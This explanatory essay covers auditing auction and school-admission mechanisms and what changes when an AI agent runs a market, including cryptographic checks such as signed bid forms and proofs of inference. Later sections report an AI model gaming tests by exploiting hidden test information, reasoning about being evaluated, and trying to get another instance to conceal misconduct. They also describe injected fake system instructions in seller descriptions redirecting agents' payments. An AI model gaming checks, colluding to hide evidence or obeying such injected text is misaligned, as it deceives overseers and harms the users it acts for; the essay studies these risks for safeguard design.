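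Immediate Acceptance is easier to audit, but it can leave families worse off for ranking schools honestly. Suppose Cara really had ranked North first. Under Immediate Acceptance, Cara would get North and Ben South in the first round, leaving Ana with West. Ana would have got South if she had ranked it first, because her score there is higher than Ben's. Deferred Acceptance would have given her South even though she didn't rank it first. That mechanism is strategy-proof for students, which may be why cities such as Boston, New York and Denver adopted it. Other districts, including Seattle and Miami-Dade, were still using Immediate Acceptance when Grigoryan and Möller wrote.

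Intermediate procedures, which make places final only after several rounds, don't offer a compromise on auditability. Grigoryan and Möller find that Immediate Acceptance is the only member of this family with an index of two, and that auditing any of the others can require all participants to compare notes.

| Rules | Is honest reporting always best? | Participants who must compare notes |
|---|---|---|
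| First-price auction | No | 2 |
| Second-price auction | Yes | Everyone |
| Immediate Acceptance | No | 2 |
| Deferred Acceptance | Yes | Everyone |
| Serial dictatorship | Yes | 2 |

In a serial dictatorship, students choose in a fixed order that everyone knows. If a student misses out on a school she preferred and someone later in the order gets it, the two of them can expose the breach. The rules are strategy-proof and easy to audit, but a single order for all schools can't give one child priority at her sister's school and another priority at the school next door.

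A low index also doesn't guarantee that participants will compare notes. In a case of favouritism, one of the two people who would need to do so is usually the one who benefited. The friend who won the painting with a bid of 70 has no reason to show that bid to the man who offered 100.

### Published cutoffs and one school at a time

A school authority can give students enough information to check their results without having to find one another. Hakimov and Raghavan (2026), in *Improving Transparency and Verifiability in School Admissions*, distinguish two doubts a student may have: whether the authority computed her match correctly, which they call the verifiability problem, and whether it used the promised procedure at all, which they call the transparency problem.

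Hakimov and Raghavan offer two solutions to the verifiability problem. The authority can publish each school's cutoff, the minimum score needed to get in. Each student can then check that her place is at her favourite school among those whose cutoffs she meets. (If schools reserve some places for particular groups, as in the model of *Verifiable affirmative action in school admissions* (2025), they need separate cutoffs for those places.) Alternatively, the authority can ask each student for one school at a time and tell her the answer before she names another. She then knows that every school she preferred to her final placement has rejected her, because she applied to each one. Hakimov and Raghavan also call such multi-stage procedures "predictable".

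Neither solution is enough against a dishonest authority, as the swap between Ana and Ben shows. If the authority publishes only final cutoffs, it can truthfully report 90 for all three schools. Ana's 70 is too low for North and Ben's 70 is too low for South, so neither has grounds to complain. If the authority only asks students to name one school at a time, it can tell Ana that North has rejected her and Ben that South has rejected him. Ana then names South, Ben names North, and both get in. Each can assume that a student with a higher score applied first to the school that rejected them.

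Hakimov and Raghavan's main result is that the two solutions together also solve the transparency problem. The authority asks each student for one school at a time and publishes interim cutoffs. In the first round, Ana applies to North, Ben to South and Cara to West. To carry out the swap, the authority has to reject Ana or Ben, say Ana. It must publish a cutoff above 70 for North, or she will see that she qualified. It can't report that South or West is still empty, because Ben and Cara have just applied there and would know this was false. The published cutoffs therefore show that all three places are taken. But Ana doesn't have one, and if she knows there are only two other students, she knows the authority is lying.

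Hakimov and Raghavan also ran a laboratory experiment comparing procedures that implement Deferred Acceptance. It measured how well students could use feedback to verify their matches, according to a seminar summary by Hakimov. The results strongly supported the proposed solutions. This is evidence that people can do the checking, which a proof can't establish. But the experiment mainly addressed the verifiability problem, and the support for protection against a corrupt authority is theoretical. The combined procedure also takes longer than collecting one list from each family, since a student may have to respond several times.

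### What a promise of Deferred Acceptance guarantees

Deferred Acceptance may be easier to police than its index suggests, because the index, which equals the number of applicants, reflects the worst case. Möller identifies which breaches can escape detection when students see more than their own results. In his main model, everyone knows all the priority scores and sees who got which place, but students' rankings stay private.

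A result is stable if no student would rather have a place that is empty or went to someone with a lower score, and no student has a place she would rather refuse. Möller proves that a breach of Deferred Acceptance can go undetected by every individual student only if its results are always stable. If a result is unstable, a student can see that a place she wanted is empty or went to someone with a lower score, which Deferred Acceptance never allows. If the result is stable, each student can suppose that everyone else got their first choice, in which case Deferred Acceptance would have produced the same result. Möller argues that this also holds if students see only their own scores and placements and the schools' cutoffs.

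The swap between Ana and Ben is stable, so final cutoffs didn't reveal it. It harmed both of them, but it didn't let anyone take a seat ahead of a student with higher priority. Deferred Acceptance already gives every student the best school she could get in any stable result, so an authority that switches to another stable result can make students worse off but can't get a colleague's child into a school the child prefers.

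The guarantee depends on the favoured child's family being willing to report the favour. Suppose North admits a child with a score of 50 and publishes a false cutoff of 75. Ana, with 70, believes she just missed out. Only the student admitted with 50 can see that the cutoff is false. Möller notes that his model excludes bribes to cover up a deviation and bribes that affect the information students supply. In the American college admissions scandal of 2019, for instance, officials used fabricated athletic credentials, so even an honest calculation would have admitted the wrong people.

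Möller also shows that ruling out every undetectable breach severely limits the rules an authority can use. If the rules must also be strategy-proof and stable, only a serial dictatorship qualifies. If they must be strategy-proof and efficient, meaning that no one can gain without someone else losing, the authority needs a sequential dictatorship, in which earlier students' placements can determine who chooses next.

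Another popular procedure, top trading cycles, lets students trade their priorities. If Ana has the top score at South but prefers North, and Ben has the top score at North but prefers South, they trade and both get their first choices. But an authority with a hidden aim, such as balancing neighbourhoods, could leave Ana at South and Ben at North. Each would assume that the other hadn't wanted to trade, so neither would notice that the authority had failed to deliver the efficient result it promised. Boston considered both procedures in 2005 and chose Deferred Acceptance, partly because its committee thought that trading behind the scenes would make assignments less transparent, a concern that Möller's results support.

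### Checking a lottery

Many school applicants have equal priority, and authorities often break the ties by lottery. *Making school choice lotteries transparent* (2025) points out that students usually don't know their lottery results when they submit their lists, and recommends telling them beforehand. A student who can list only a few schools would then know not to waste a place on the most popular one if her lottery number is bad. Two theoretical models and laboratory experiments support this advice.

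Telling students early also prevents the authority from choosing lottery numbers after it has read the lists, much as announcing a reserve price early prevents a seller from fitting it to the bids. But the authority could still have rigged the draw. A public random seed, a number that the authority can't choose or predict, lets applicants check for this:

1. The authority closes applications and publishes the application numbers, along with a formula that turns each application number and the seed into a lottery number.
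2. A public event supplies the seed, for example the winning numbers in a state lottery on a date announced in advance.
3. Each applicant puts her application number and the seed into the formula and checks that she gets the lottery number the authority gave her.

The order of these steps matters. If the authority could pick the seed itself, it could have a computer try different seeds until one put a colleague's child first. With 1,000 applicants, this would take about 1,000 attempts on average, which is almost no work for a computer. If the authority knew the seed before it closed the list, it could try different application numbers for the child until one put the child first.

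An applicant can check her lottery number without anyone else's help. She still needs cutoffs or an audit to check that the authority used the number correctly when it assigned places.

### Samples and complete records

An outside auditor can collect information from people who would never compare notes on their own. How much he needs depends partly on what happens to an operator he catches. An operator who cares only about money has no reason to cheat if

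probability of detection × penalty > gain from cheating,

where the penalty includes any money she has to pay back. Overcharging for the painting gains 29. If the chance of detection is 50 per cent, a penalty above 58 is enough to deter her. If the chance is 1 per cent, the penalty has to exceed 2,900.

Random samples can easily leave the chance that low. Suppose 1,000 students take part under Immediate Acceptance, and only one pair of them holds the evidence of a breach. An auditor who questions 100 students at random has a 10 per cent chance of picking the first member of the pair, but the chance that he picks both is

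(100/1,000) × (99/999) ≈ 0.0099,

or about 1 per cent. He would have to question more than 700 students to have an even chance. If the authority had cheated so often that 100 separate pairs held evidence, the same sample of 100 students would contain at least one complete pair about 64 per cent of the time.

Under Deferred Acceptance, he wouldn't detect a breach like the swap between Ana and Ben even if he questioned 999 students. Those students' lists, scores and results wouldn't rule out an honest explanation involving the one student he hadn't questioned.

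Samples work much better when a single file can reveal a problem. At Chicago's failure rate, a random sample of 100 admissions would contain about 38 failures, so auditors could have estimated the scale of the problem without checking all 18,200. An auditor with a sample is also better placed than students to catch a false cutoff. He only has to draw the file of the child who got into North with 50 and compare that score with the published 75, which doesn't require the family's cooperation. But if there were only one such child among 1,000 admissions, a sample of 100 would still miss the file nine times out of ten.

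To detect breaches that involve several participants, an auditor needs a complete log of the reports, scores and results. The auditor can then run the promised procedure and compare the outcomes, so the auditability index no longer limits what the audit can detect. Access to such a log will also affect what the court-ordered monitor of Google's ad auctions can find.

But the operator usually keeps the log and can alter it to fit the result. To hide the swap between Ana and Ben, she would change Cara's list so that North came first. The auditor's calculation would then match the swapped result. To detect the change, he has to ask participants whether their entries are correct, and he can again use a sample. If the operator has changed one entry among 1,000, questioning 100 students gives a 10 per cent chance of finding it. With ten changed entries, the chance of finding at least one is about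 65 per cent.

The authority could also let every student look up her own entry in the log that the auditor uses. Cara could then report the change by herself. One student who checks her entry and an auditor who recalculates the result could together detect a breach that would otherwise require all 1,000 students to compare notes. The students don't have to show each other their lists, but the auditor sees all the lists unless the authority supplies a zero-knowledge proof instead.

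An authority could save money on audits by using heavier penalties to make up for a low chance of detection, but this is risky when auditors can't easily separate fraud from error. With a 1 per cent chance of detection, the penalty has to be more than 100 times the gain to deter cheating, and a principal who misunderstood a rule might face the same penalty as one who admitted her relatives. Complete records let the authority deter cheating with smaller penalties, which do less harm to someone who made an honest mistake.

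## What changes when the operator is an AI agent?

An audit compares what an operator did with the rules it promised to follow. The comparison is simple enough when the rules allow only one correct result. It gets harder when the operator also decides what counts as a bid, which is the kind of judgement a company might hand to an AI agent.

### Three kinds of automated operator

Fixed auction software applies a rule that a programmer wrote. Given bids of 100 and 80, it picks the same winner and price every time. It can still favour someone, as Google's Last Look did, but only because a person built in the advantage.

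Software with a learned pricing rule tries changes to a reserve price or a ranking and keeps those that increase some measure, usually revenue. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) studies shopping platforms whose customers send AI agents to choose for them. These agents tend to prefer products near the top of a list. The platform's ranking program learns by trial and error to exploit this tendency for profit, even if nobody at the platform knows the tendency exists, and sellers separately learn to do the same with their product descriptions.

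A language-model agent can have much more freedom. Suppose one bidder writes "100, if you can deliver by Friday" and another writes "80". The agent has to decide whether the first message is a valid bid, whether to ask about the delivery date and how long to wait for an answer. It may also decide whom to admit. In Akbarpour and Li's model, the rules settle all this beforehand, so a losing bidder only has to wonder whether somebody bid more. With the agent, each decision left to it adds another innocent explanation for losing. For example, it might have rejected the bidder's condition or closed the sale before he replied.

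In the ad auctions that American courts and regulators dealt with in 2026, ordinary programs computed the rankings and prices. Amazon's soft reserve was the sort of estimate that software can learn from past sales.

Language models have so far entered markets mainly as participants. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) reports that companies that ship goods are beginning to let models choose their carriers. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which 69 Anthropic employees let the company's Claude models buy and sell their belongings. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. They negotiated directly with one another, and the software running the market only assigned turns at random.

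In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect AI agents to appear first in markets that already use human intermediaries, such as estate agents and headhunters. An AI broker would be an operator if it decided which buyer heard about which offer. A search found no accounts from 2026 of a market run by a language model, though companies may be running such markets without publishing the details.

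### An operator with a favourite

Suppose a first-price auction for the painting receives bids of 100 and 80, and the operator sells it for 80 to the lower bidder, whom it favours. The higher bidder learns only that he lost. The auction is still credible under Akbarpour and Li's definition, because they assume that the operator wants revenue and would never give up 20 to favour a bidder.

An ascending auction has the same weakness if the operator talks to each bidder privately. The operator can keep raising the price it quotes to the first bidder until he drops out at 100, then tell the second bidder that he has won at 75. Even strong credibility, which rules out private deals with one bidder, assumes that the seller makes such deals for money.

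Mild favouritism costs the seller little. Suppose the operator values a win for its favourite as much as some amount of extra revenue, called the bonus. It then gives him the item whenever his bid is less than the bonus short of the top bid. The table assumes two bidders with values spread evenly between 0 and 100, who don't suspect favouritism and bid half their values.

| Bonus | Share of auctions the favourite wins | Seller's average revenue |
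|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33.3 |
| 10 | 68% | 32.5 |
| 20 | 82% | 30.4 |
| 50 | 100% | 25.0 |

A bonus of 10 increases the favourite's wins by more than a third but reduces revenue by less than 3 per cent, so an owner who watched only revenue could easily miss the favouritism.

Publishing the true price would show the first bidder that 80 had beaten his 100. The operator could announce a price of 101 instead, and only the second bidder would know that this was false. It could even charge the second bidder 50. Akbarpour and Li don't count that as a safe deviation, because the winner can see that the price is wrong. However, he has no reason to complain.

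Human sellers don't always maximise revenue either. In an experiment by Dianat and Freer, sellers charged exactly the second-highest bid in 20 per cent of auctions. Dianat and Freer explain their results with a model in which sellers feel discomfort when they break a rule. Part of the discomfort is fixed and part grows with the overcharge, so a seller follows the rules when there is little to gain. The experiment provides little evidence about favouritism, because the sellers had no reason to prefer either buyer.

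### Goals from the owner

An AI operator's owner can instruct it in one sentence to favour a particular participant. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a hypothetical agent that a user asks to buy a phonograph for under $500. The platform that supplies the agent has instructed it to favour certain sellers, even when they charge more. The user doesn't see this instruction, and the agent works partly for the platform.

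Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, tested how much such instructions matter when sellers know more than their customers. Their simulated markets work like a town with four garages and four car owners, all played by OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Each car is equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and only the garages can tell which. An expensive repair costs the garage 6 and fixes either problem, while a cheap one costs 2 and fixes only the small problem. A working car is worth 10 to its owner. They ran 50 one-off markets under each set of conditions and, under most sets, also ran 15 markets of 16 rounds each.

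Sellers given no goal, and those told to pursue their own interest, tried to cheat customers when the rules allowed it. In the one-off markets, sellers told to care about inequality or about everyone's total gain hardly cheated. Over 16 rounds, the sellers told to care about inequality did more unnecessary expensive repairs, though they rarely left a big problem unfixed. Letting customers recognise sellers from earlier rounds had small and inconsistent effects on honesty.

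Some markets also let customers verify which repair they had received, but over 16 rounds these did no better than markets without any rules. In theory, verification should be enough to keep sellers honest. A garage that charges 7 for the expensive repair and 3 for the cheap one makes a profit of 1 either way, so customers can see that it has no reason to choose the wrong repair. The model customers, however, looked for low prices and ignored the profit margins. A credible auction could have the same problem, since bidders may not choose it over a riskier one if they don't understand why its operator has no reason to cheat.

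AI models with better information don't always profit from it. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) had models bargain by text as buyers and sellers, and found that the less informed side benefited from its ignorance, the opposite of what theory predicts.

### Goals and habits from training

Training can also lead a model to pursue something its owner did not intend. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted source code that described the expected answer.

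METR doesn't give a percentage, but the cheating had a large effect on its results. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. The wording of the instructions may have affected how often the model cheated. OpenAI had to approve the post, although METR says this requirement didn't change any of its conclusions.

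These tasks did not involve markets, but a company might judge an AI operator by its average sale price or the number of deals it closes. A model that cheats to raise a test score might also break auction rules to improve those figures.

Training can leave a model with habits that affect the result even if the model has no hidden goal. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated markets of up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, in which AI assistants ordered from agents representing restaurants and contractors. Each experiment ran five times. Assistants chose the first proposal they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time and rarely chose the third. This generally gave the first business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, though in the mildest case the advantage was 4.5-fold, with 60 per cent choosing the first proposal and 13.3 per cent the third.

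An AI operator with this habit might sell the painting for 80 because that bid arrived before the bid of 100. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may be better at comparing offers. An operator could also exploit the habit in other agents by delivering a favoured seller's proposal first, without misreporting anything.

### Goals hidden in a bid

A participant can try to give the operator a new goal. In another of Bansal and colleagues' experiments, some businesses added false instructions to their descriptions. One restaurant marked the end of its description and then added what looked like a system instruction to always choose that restaurant. With GPT-4o and two open-weight models, such instructions often redirected all payments to the dishonest business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted the simpler version but was somewhat vulnerable to a stronger one,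 which claimed that competitors were under investigation or closed because of contamination.

A bidder could hide similar text in a bid. Fixed auction software wouldn't act on it, because it stores text without interpreting it. For example, *BazaarBench* (2026) simulates a second-hand marketplace with 100 AI agents, where ten of the 31 possible actions accept free text that the platform only stores. A language-model operator, however, has to interpret such text to do its job.

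### What nobody seems to have tested

In all these market experiments, models traded while ordinary software ran the market. Bansal and colleagues' server handled searches, messages and payments according to fixed rules. In *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), three models bid against one another and a program computed the winner and the price. *Do Language Models Deceive?* reports that models participating in simulated art auctions deceived in 44 per cent of competitive interactions without being instructed to, but the study relied on the models' own labels for their tactics.

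Research on markets without prices has the same gap. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) finds that LLM applicants readily misreport their preferences under the Boston mechanism (also called Immediate Acceptance) when doing so helps them. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) compares how models and people judge the fairness of an allocation, but the models don't decide who gets what.

A search found no experiments in which a model is itself the auctioneer, broker or matchmaker, so these studies can't be used to estimate how often a model in that position would invent a bid or favour a participant. Dianat and Freer's experiment would be easy to adapt by giving a model the seller's role. Telling the model something about the bidders would also test for favouritism.

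### Who pays the penalty?

Deterrence requires the expected penalty to exceed the gain from cheating. A human auctioneer who cheats may pay a fine or lose customers. When the operator is an AI, its owner bears both losses. The model has no money of its own, so a penalty can influence it only through its stated goal or the owner's actions.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows how a penalty can influence an AI agent through the agent's goal. The sellers and buyers were all GPT-4o agents. A seller earned $4 for an honestly described high-quality item, $1 for an honestly described low-quality one, and $6 for a low-quality one passed off as high-quality. In one version of the market, customer ratings were the only deterrent to this deception. Lei and colleagues probed the sellers' plans and found that every seller intended to exploit the final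 rounds, when bad ratings would no longer matter.

In the other version, sellers could back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and would receive the deposit if the claim was false. Losing the deposit turned the seller's $6 profit into a $2 loss. A seller that made the deposit would therefore earn more by honestly selling high-quality items if buyers challenged more than a quarter of its false claims. Average counterfeit sales fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run, even though total sales rose from 357 to 462.

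Each version had only five runs, and the number of counterfeit sales varied widely from run to run. The sellers' instructions also told them to pursue profit and let them advertise any quality, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would cheat under more neutral instructions. The deposit worked because losing it reduced the sellers' profit. It might not deter an operator with a different goal, such as a win for the second bidder.

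A fine on the owner punishes the right party if the owner ordered the favouritism. If the favouritism comes from the model's training, the owner can change the instructions or switch to another model, but the company that trained the model may pay nothing. If a bidder hid an instruction in his bid, the owner pays the fine for favouritism that benefits the bidder, although the fine would at least encourage the owner to screen bids. Anthropic writes that legal frameworks for models that transact on people's behalf don't yet exist.

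Reputation deters an operator only if participants notice that something is wrong. Project Deal included test runs in which a weaker Claude model traded for some employees. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, and the median price was $12. Yet participants rated deals by the two models almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Neither model was cheating, but an AI operator that took a similar amount from each customer might not get many complaints.

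### One model on both sides

Shahidi and colleagues think a few firms may come to dominate the supply of agents if successful agent companies need to build their own models. The same model might then run a market and bid for many of its participants. In the Project Deal run that determined the real trades, every buyer and seller used Claude Opus 4.5.

Auction rules could protect a bidder less if the operator has access to the same model the bidder uses. Akbarpour and Li's operator learns what bidders are willing to pay only from their messages. An operator with the model could also give a copy of it different values, see how it bids, and use the results to work out the real bidder's value from his bid. The first-price rule would still stop the operator from charging him more than he bid, but the operator could use the information to set the reserve price in the next sale.

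A platform that supplies the bidding agents and earns more from high bids has little reason to stop the agents from overbidding. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) finds that when small reasoning models choose the wrong bid, they tend to choose the largest bid available. In a first-price market, replacing their choices with the bids calculated to be best would cut the seller's revenue by $13,000 to $55,000 per 1,000 decisions.

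Similar models can also act alike without any agreement. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, 50 simulated shippers used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On the first day, the same carrier was the most common first choice for every model, and it received up to 76 per cent of requests. If the operator's model also favoured that carrier, the shippers' agents might not flag its repeated wins as suspicious.

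In *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion*, when there were few bidders, models in repeated Dutch auctions got better prices than they would have under competition, even without communicating. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) finds that model sellers collude significantly more when they can exchange messages. Neither study includes a model as operator, but METR reports that the incidents OpenAI shared with it included attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to have another instance of the model conceal evidence of misconduct. Bidders should therefore be cautious about relying on an agent to report an operator that uses the same model.

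A shared supplier could also make cheating easier to detect. Exposing an overcharge in a second-price auction can require every bidder to compare bids with the others, and a company that bid for all of them would already have that information. But it would have less reason to look for an overcharge if it also ran the auction.

### The case for an AI operator

An AI operator could still be easier to supervise than a human auctioneer, because its owner can record its instructions, its written reasoning, and every message it receives and sends. A stamp dealer who charges a customer his full bid leaves no such record of his reasons.

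The owner can also test an AI operator before using it. A tester could swap the names on the bids of 100 and 80, run the auction 1,000 times and check whether the second bidder wins more often than he should. Bansal and colleagues recommend simulating whole markets, because some problems appear only when many agents interact.

METR's findings partly support this view. Its tests caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating, and OpenAI found other incidents while monitoring the model inside the company. METR was reassured that the misconduct was fairly obvious, and would worry more about a later model that seemed much better behaved, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. GPT-5.6 Sol already reasoned about the tests it was taking, so a model might run a rehearsal honestly and behave differently in a real auction.

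Written reasoning isn't a perfect record either. In *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, models sometimes passed over the bid that their own reasoning had ranked best. A simple program caught most of the costly errors by comparing the reasoning with the final answer, which it couldn't have done without the written record. But the owner normally controls that record, as Amazon controlled its internal reports on ad prices.

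## Which parts of an AI operator's work can be verified?

The owner of an AI operator can record everything it does, but bidders who don't trust the owner need checks they can carry out themselves. Such checks exist for only some steps of the operator's work.

Suppose an AI agent is selling 100 hours of computing time, and three bidders write to it:

- A university lab: "60 hours, please. We can pay $5 an hour."
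- A film studio: "Up to 60 hours at $4 an hour."
- A start-up: "We need 40 hours. $2 an hour, or $6 if we can start tonight."

The agent has announced the many-item version of the second-price rule. The hours go to the highest bidders, and each winner pays what its hours would have been worth to the others. The machines are free tonight, so the start-up's bid is $6 an hour. It gets 40 hours and the lab gets 60. If either had not bid, the studio would have used that winner's hours, which it values at $4 each. The start-up therefore pays $160 and the lab $240, a total of $400.

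If the agent reads the start-up's bid as $2, the start-up gets nothing. The studio gets 40 hours for $80, the lab pays $160 for its 60 hours, and revenue falls to $240. An agent that favoured the studio could produce this result just by misreading one sentence, without inventing a bid or misstating a price.

### Receiving the requests

Each bidder can sign its request with a cryptographic key. The agent then returns a signed receipt and posts a fingerprint of the request, as in Parkes and colleagues' auction, so the bidder can prove what it wrote and that it met the deadline. If the bidder's signature also covers the sale number, the agent can't reuse a request from an earlier sale.

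A receipt doesn't show whether a bidder is real. It doesn't keep the request secret either, because the agent has to read the text to work with it.

Software can also check each message against the rules of the sale before delivering it. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, propose a checking layer for A2A, a standard that Google introduced for messages between AI agents. A2A specifies how agents find one another and hand over tasks, but it doesn't define what makes a bid valid or a negotiation fair. In the computing-time sale, this layer could reject a request for 140 hours or a late bid.

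Albayaydh and Zhao tested two language models, with 30 trials under each condition. When the agents had to follow a structured protocol, every negotiation ended in agreement. In free conversation, about 97 per cent did with one model and 93 per cent with the other. That is a difference of one or two negotiations out of 30, so it is weak evidence that structure helps. Adding the checks made the outcomes less variable.

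In a separate auction experiment, the allocation was always efficient. One model bid its true value in every trial, while the other usually bid close to its true value but matched it exactly in only 3.3 per cent of trials. In the task that most resembles the computing-time sale, three agents had to agree on a fair division, and they did so in only 4.2 per cent of runs.

These experiments tested how agents negotiate and bid, not whether an operator is honest. A message that changed the start-up's $6 to $2 would pass a check of the rules, because $2 is a valid bid.

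### Letting the bidder sign the numbers

The simplest protection against a misreading is to have the bidder approve it:

1. Before the sale, the owner publishes a form, the auction rule and the code that applies the rule.
2. The agent fills in the form from each request, with the number of hours, the price per hour and the start time.
3. Each bidder corrects its form if necessary and signs it.
4. After the deadline, the published code checks the signatures and calculates the result from the signed forms alone.

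If the agent writes $2, the start-up changes it to $6 before signing. The wrong figure may come from error or bias in the model, or from an instruction hidden in the studio's request. None of this affects the price as long as bidders correct their forms, because the code never uses the model's output.

The signature proves that the start-up accepted these numbers for this sale. Signatures also prevent the agent from misreporting a real bid. To charge the winners $4.90 an hour, the agent would need a form with that price signed by the studio, and it can't forge the studio's signature.

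The model can still influence what bidders sign. For example, it might tell the start-up that bids above $3 are a waste of money. The start-up may leave the signing to its own AI agent, which could make the same mistake if it uses the same model. The form also limits what a bidder can ask for. Without a field for the start time, the start-up would have to choose between $2 and $6. If it chose $6, it might pay $4 an hour for time on Friday that is worth only $2 to it.

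In a stricter version, the bidding start-up runs the reading program on its own computer and sends the operator only a sealed form. The operator's agent never sees the request, so it can't leak the text or react to it before the deadline. But then the operator needs only ordinary auction software to run the auction, not an AI agent.

A search found no published test of signed readings. The closest design is in *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets*, by Lauri Lovén and colleagues, where bidders send signed messages directly to every participant rather than through the operator.

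### When the model has to judge

Signed forms from the bidders don't help with some decisions. Suppose the owner has promised to give 20 of the hours to whichever request would benefit the public most. The lab, the studio and the start-up would each sign a form ranking its own work first, so the agent has to choose.

A proof of inference shows that a particular model produced a particular answer from a particular text. The operator first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by its training. After the model answers, the operator proves that the answer follows from those weights and the text. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the main techniques. A model mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and a method called sumcheck lets a verifier test a sum of a billion terms in about 30 short rounds of random challenges. For other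 operations, the proof shows that each input and its output appear together in a table of correct pairs.

Language models normally calculate with rounded decimals, and the result can depend on the order in which the processor adds them, which makes an exact proof difficult. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and proves every step of that version, including the random choice of each token (a word or part of a word). The random choices depend on a number that the client supplies. Otherwise the agent could run the model on the three requests repeatedly until it picked the studio, and then prove only that run. In an auction, every bidder would have to contribute to this number.

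The whole-number version differs somewhat from the original model. For Qwen2.5-32B, which has about 32 billion weights, the two versions preferred the same next token in 86.3 per cent of cases. Two related models lost less than two percentage points on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic when converted to whole numbers. Because the versions differ, anyone testing the agent for bias should test the whole-number one.

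A proof of inference shows that a particular model made the choice, but not that the choice was impartial. The proof would still be valid if training had left the model with a preference for film studios, if the owner had instructed the model to prefer the studio, or if the studio had hidden such an instruction in its request. Publishing the owner's instructions and the requests would expose the last two.

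But a proof can make other evidence, such as an auditor's tests, more useful. An auditor can test the model by swapping the names on the requests, but the operator could hand over an impartial model and use a different one in the sale. With a proof, bidders know that the tested model made the choice. The operator also has to commit to its instructions before the requests arrive. Otherwise, it could try different wordings until the model favored the studio.

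### What a proof of inference costs

Solberg proved a 4,096-token run of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor (GPU) for 6.4 cents. Across the models tested, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the whole-number version. Three short requests and the agent's instructions would fit easily into 4,096 tokens.

Other systems vary widely. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured DeepProve on GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove a run of a model with 7 billion weights. Xia and colleagues caution that published figures aren't directly comparable, because the hardware, security levels and text lengths differ.

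| System | Model | Proving time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens; 398 s for 16,384 | Solberg |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400.7 billion weights) | About 9 s per 1,000 tokens, in batches | Solberg |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | About 19 s per 1,000 tokens (vendor's figure) | Xia and colleagues |
| zkLLM | A model with 13 billion weights | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | Xia and colleagues |
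| DeepProve, without a GPU | GPT-2 Small and Large | 104 s and 526 s for 16 tokens | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |

A cost of 6.4 cents hardly matters in a $400 sale, but it would be 8 per cent of the price of an 80-cent ad click. The proof also takes a minute and a half, which is too long to delay a web page. An ad exchange could at most produce proofs for some of its auctions afterwards.

Sable's proofs are also large, at about 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens, and take 19 seconds to check on one processor core. They aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights. Solberg therefore recommends the system for open models and for verifiers such as auditors. An auditor would also suit the computing-time sale, because the verifier needs the text that the model read. If the bidders themselves checked a proof covering all three requests, each would see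 what the others had written.

FlashProve, developed by Anthropic, hides the model's weights. According to Solberg, it doesn't check random sampling, and by default each proof covers only the next token after the text. A one-token proof could be enough if the agent's whole answer were a single token, such as a bidder's number.

Some designs save work by accepting a less exact guarantee. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) keeps the original model with its rounded decimals and checks random samples of the calculation. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the calculation, or replace just under half of the tokens in every answer, and still pass. The check can expose a company that advertises a large model and secretly runs a small one. Song says it doesn't protect against small changes to the output, so it doesn't protect a bid, where changing a 6 to a 2 loses the start-up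 its 40 hours. Lowering the limit from half to 10 per cent would make proofs take about 6.6 times as much work, and one changed token would still pass in any answer longer than ten tokens.

### Attested hardware and repeat runs

Trusted hardware can identify the model much faster than a proof of inference can. The program can have the chip's signed statement include fingerprints of the weights, the instructions, the requests and the answer. Either method lets bidders check which model ran on which text, but not whether it judged fairly. Song points out that with trusted hardware, bidders have to trust the chip's maker, its firmware and its resistance to eavesdropping, and that it works only on certain processors.

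If the weights are public, bidders can also rerun the model themselves. This works best if the agent reads each request separately. A bidder then needs only its own request, the agent's instructions and the random seed to repeat the reading, and no other bidder's text can influence the result. But rounding differences can make two honest runs give different answers, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the agent cheated.

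### Applying the rule

Once the bidders have signed their numbers, anyone who has the forms can run the published code. It should give the start-up 40 hours and the lab 60, at $4 an hour. If the bidders want to keep their forms private, an auditor can run the code, or the operator can provide a zero-knowledge proof of the result. Neither method shows whether every form came from a real bidder. If the owner adds a form from an invented bidder offering $4.90 an hour for 60 hours, the code will correctly charge the lab and the start-up $490 between them.

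Lovén and colleagues studied how much an operator can gain this way in markets for shared computing capacity, where AI agents buy services for their users. They prove that a version of Akbarpour and Li's trilemma holds when bidders compete for shared capacity. The result depends on sharing because, if each bidder had a separate machine, no bidder's price would depend on another's bid, and the operator would have nothing to misreport.

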